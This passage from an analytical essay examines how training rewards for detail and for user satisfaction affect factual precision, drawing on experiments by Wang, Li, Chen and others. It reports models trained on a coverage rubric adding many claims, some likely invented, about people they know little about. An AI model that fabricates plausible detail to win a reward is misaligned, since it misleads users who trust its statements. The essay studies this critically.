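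With the rubric alone, the share of fully supported answers fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the number of claims per answer also rose from 16 to 36. If claims fail independently, the 21.4% figure implies that each claim had about a 91% chance of being supported. At that rate, only about 3% of answers with 36 claims would be fully supported, which is lower than the actual 9.7%. This calculation is rough because errors cluster in obscure subjects, but it gives no sign that the average claim became less reliable.

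Li and colleagues had earlier used a similar checklist, but included only facts that the model itself had stated in one of eight attempts and that Wikipedia supported, so the checklist rewarded detail the model had a basis for. Without a separate reward for truthfulness, the checklist raised coverage on LongFact from 61% to 73%, while precision fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. With both rewards, coverage reached 78% and precision 70.4%.

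When Li and colleagues rewarded truthfulness alone, precision on LongFact rose to 79.3%. But when GPT-4.1 was told to judge both factuality and comprehensiveness, it chose these answers over the original model's only 37% of the time. It chose the answers from the model trained on the checklist alone 95% of the time, although they were slightly less precise than the original model's. Training on such a judge's verdicts would probably reward detail more than accuracy.

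### Detail the model doesn't have

The average results of the rubric experiment obscure the case that matters most for fabrication, in which a model has to write from memory about people it has little information about. After training on the rubric alone, the model based on Llama 8B made about 31 claims per biography, up from about 13, but its coverage score stayed at about 0.05. Almost none of the biographies were fully supported before or after training.

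Wang and colleagues set this test aside because the model's lack of knowledge limits the results regardless of the reward. The test still shows how a reward for detail affects a model that has few true details to give. They don't report how many of the 18 additional claims were false, but a model that can supply so few of the main facts about a person is unlikely to know 18 minor ones.

The rubric gives credit for each point covered and subtracts nothing for errors, much like the short-answer tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In this experiment, the pressure to be informative is a scoring rule that encourages guessing. The reward does not depend on what the listener already knows, so the extra claims are not evidence that the model had learned a conversational norm.

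Chen and colleagues' results suggest that detail is not harmful in itself, since a model can learn to give much more of it and still become more precise if unsupported claims lower its reward. Training on human preferences protects less against fabrication, because people comparing two replies often can't tell which details are invented. Their choices may then reward a plausible false detail as much as a true one, as Wang and colleagues' reward for the number of claims did. This fits the increase in unverified claims that Liang and colleagues found when they rewarded user satisfaction. But all the experiments that varied rewards for detail used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how far such rewards shaped the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.
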